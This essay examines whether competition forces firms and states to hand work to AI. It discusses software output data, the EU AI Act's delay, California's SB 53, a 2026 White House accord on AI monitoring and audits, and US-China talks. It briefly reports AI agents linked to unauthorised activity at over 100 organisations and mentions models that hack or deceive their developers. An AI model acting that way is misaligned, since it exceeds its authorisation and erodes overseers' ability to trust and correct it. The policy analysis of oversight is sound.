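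Software is the best place to look for the effects of newer AI systems, because programmers adopted them early and leave detailed records of their work. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, according to a September 2026 article by the MIT Sloan School of Management. Downloads did not rise correspondingly. If the 180% and 30% increases applied to the same project, each release would involve more than twice as much coding activity as before.

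One possible explanation is that people still have to decide what to build, review the code and judge whether it is ready. These steps would then be the bottleneck, like the managers' approvals in the freight company, and a competitor that removed them could gain an advantage. Another is that much of the extra activity may have been worth little, in which case removing the reviewers would only let more bad software through. The totals alone can't distinguish these explanations.

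Of these measures, downloads come closest to measuring market success. If AI lets every team release 30% more software while users download about as much as before, the average release gets fewer downloads and no team gains on the others. But a team might lose downloads to the rest if it were the only one to give up AI. That risk is enough to keep every team using AI, though it gives no team a reason to replace the people who decide what to release.

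AI developers delegate more than most firms. Calvin's list includes Anthropic's figure that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI development tasks, which is based on Anthropic's own rating of the work. Anthropic's success doesn't clearly support the second condition, because the company also has some of the best models and a great deal of money, and we can't tell how much of its success comes from delegation.

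The incidents of 2026 show that delegating work to AI can currently set a developer back. By late October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. Investigating these cases, repairing the defences and stopping training took time that a better-supervised system might have saved. For now, the most successful developer is probably one that delegates a lot and also checks a lot. Whether this remains true depends on how quickly errors become rare.

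Refusing AI looks most dangerous in computer security. Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, and Amodei described the scale as representative of what AI-driven searches were finding across the industry. If attackers can run similar searches, a company that relies only on human reviewers will probably leave many flaws for them to find. No regulator sets the rules of this contest, and anyone who finds a flaw can exploit it, so computer security belongs near the more deterministic end of Dafoe's ranking. But much of this searching was previously too large a job for any human team, so competition can make firms dependent on AI here without AI taking many jobs.

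### Laws that bind and promises that don't

Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. But he denies that anything about the future of AI is inevitable, because regulation rewards some uses of a technology and punishes others. Both claims fit conditional determinism, but they leave open whether anyone is changing the incentives for all competitors at once.

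The European Union's AI Act of 2024 comes closest. It applies to companies that sell or use AI in the EU, wherever they are based, and breaches of its main duties can bring fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. Its strictest rules for ordinary business cover "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess job or loan applicants, which must allow people to oversee them effectively. A bank therefore doesn't lose out by keeping human overseers, since its competitors in the same market have to employ them too.

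These duties have not yet started. They were due in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but a law that entered into force that July moved them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as the National Law Review reported. The European Commission had proposed the delay partly because the technical standards were not ready and partly to make European business more competitive. The Act shows that lawmakers in a large market can set rules for everyone who sells there, although concern about competitors elsewhere can influence those lawmakers, as the delay shows.

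The duties would also achieve only part of what Kulveit and colleagues want. A bank could replace 195 of its 200 loan officers with AI and keep the other 5 to oversee it. This might protect customers from bad decisions, but it would do little to preserve the influence that the 195 got from being needed by the bank.

California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, or face a fine. But companies write the frameworks themselves. Calvin complains that Anthropic wrote a separate, weaker framework to comply with the law, with no binding provisions on how it uses models internally. A law that lets each company decide what it has to do may change very little about how they compete, even if it applies to all of them.

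Competitors can also try to write the law. Anthropic shared a draft federal bill with Congress. Calvin said the bill would override significant parts of state law and make it very hard for the government to block a dangerous system. thezvi found the draft stronger than an existing proposal in some ways and weaker in others. In his second essay, Amodei took a position closer to the critics' by arguing that federal law should mostly set a minimum that states can exceed.

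Amodei proposed five elements for such a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on the use of AI to improve AI, and control over the general pace. The proposal would let regulators block the release of a model and its use inside the company. This would change the rules, since no American developer could gain by skipping the assessments. thezvi supports much of the proposal but doubts that a determined company would find the assessments hard to evade, and says Amodei has not explained how to give them "teeth".

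The United States instead has the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed on September 29, 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a single page that commits them to four layers of control. Each company will monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor to check it again, and have an independent board committee review the results. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, though President Trump called it "morally binding".

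The accord became more definite in December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by December 31, and to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027. They also "will aim to" have their board committees meet by then. A company that misses a deadline will be embarrassed but won't be fined or lose a licence.

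Voluntary standards can still become binding, as the boiler committee's did once insurers insisted on compliance. Courts could have a similar effect on AI standards, because a judge deciding whether a company took reasonable care may look at what the rest of the industry does. Baker Botts reports that a new federal task force is considering how existing liability laws could apply to AI companies, and that the Federal Trade Commission is investigating several of them. The task force's report is due around the start of February 2027. If courts did use the accord's standards to decide liability, companies that never signed the accord could also be held liable.

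The accord and most of Amodei's proposals are about models that hack, deceive their developers or help people make weapons. Gradual disempowerment could happen without any of these. An honest AI system that stayed within its authorisation would pass every audit, and an insurance company could use it to replace all its staff. Audits might even speed up such replacement by making AI more trustworthy. Most efforts to control AI in 2026 therefore did not address the competition that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

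### The United States and China

Rivalry between states is the hardest part of the competition to regulate, because no authority stands above them. Amodei considers a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, and his first reason is that authoritarian states must not build the technology first. He puts the gap between American and Chinese models at 6 to 12 months, which leaves the United States some room to slow down alone.

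How long American developers can slow down before losing their lead depends on how fast both countries move. Suppose China is 9 months behind and keeps moving at full speed, while American developers slow to half speed. China then gains half a month each month and catches up after 18 months. With a gap of 6 months it would take 12 months, and with a gap of 12 it would take 24. This assumes that Chinese developers can keep up their pace without American work to follow. thezvi thinks the American advantage is larger than Amodei suggests, especially if China would have to advance the frontier by itself. Even so, rules that bind only one country can work only for a limited time before the other country has to agree to slow down or be slowed in another way.

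Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported in September that the two governments would hold a dialogue on superintelligence by November. Amodei also mentions a hotline for reporting incidents, which could stop an accident from turning into a crisis but would not limit what either country builds.

A later understanding between Trump and Xi Jinping comes closer to a rule. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that the two leaders agreed humans must always take part in military decisions that involve AI. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the US administration's new name for AI.) No written statement from the talks includes this. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army has sought to use AI to decide faster than its adversaries,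 and that without clear limits, commanders could come to rely on AI recommendations under the pressure of war.

This is the same problem the freight company faces, except that the rival is an army and there are no customers to complain. An officer who approves each recommendation in two seconds technically takes part in the decision, so the understanding would change the contest only if it specified which decisions need a person and how much time that person must have, and if each side could check on the other. Trump has said that the United States opposes any "globalist regulation" that would control or stifle the technology.

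Stronger controls do have supporters in Washington. In November, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on artificial superintelligence. She was responding to an essay by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer. Wang had written that society should not accept a "handover" to AI, and that researchers would have to leave the "default path" to avoid one. Executives in a race rarely say that it leads somewhere people shouldn't want to go. Meta has signed the accord, but nothing in it would take Meta or its rivals off the default path.

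### Findings that would count for or against the conditional view

If firms that delegate to AI never outgrow the others, the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe won't start, and their claim about what happens when all three conditions hold will remain untested. The claim would be weakened if people kept their influence while all three held, or kept losing it at the same rate after one of them ended.

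The EU's duties for high-risk AI should provide a test from December 2027. A large bank will probably use AI both for loans, which the duties cover, and for tasks such as planning its advertising, which they mostly don't. If competition pushes people out and a common rule can restrain it, human control over loans should increase relative to human control over advertising after that date. If the overseers were nominal, with only a few seconds for each decision, that would count against the power of such rules. If the bank reduced human control equally in both areas, or in neither, something other than the rule would be responsible.

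Another comparison is with institutions that can't lose customers to a competitor, such as land registries. If they replace people with AI as quickly as banks and insurers do, competition is not the main cause, and the reason may be tight budgets, fashion or the low price of AI. Rules that bind competitors would then do less to stop the replacement of people than the conditional view implies. The comparison would need offices and firms that do similar work, because AI may be better at checking documents than at dealing with customers.

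Among developers, the result of Anthropic's delay can be checked soon. If training starts in January and the company has kept its position, the delay will show that a leader can wait six weeks without falling behind, which few people doubted. It would be more informative if a rival overtook Anthropic during the delay and Anthropic still extended it, since the February policy implies that a company that had been overtaken would go ahead with training.
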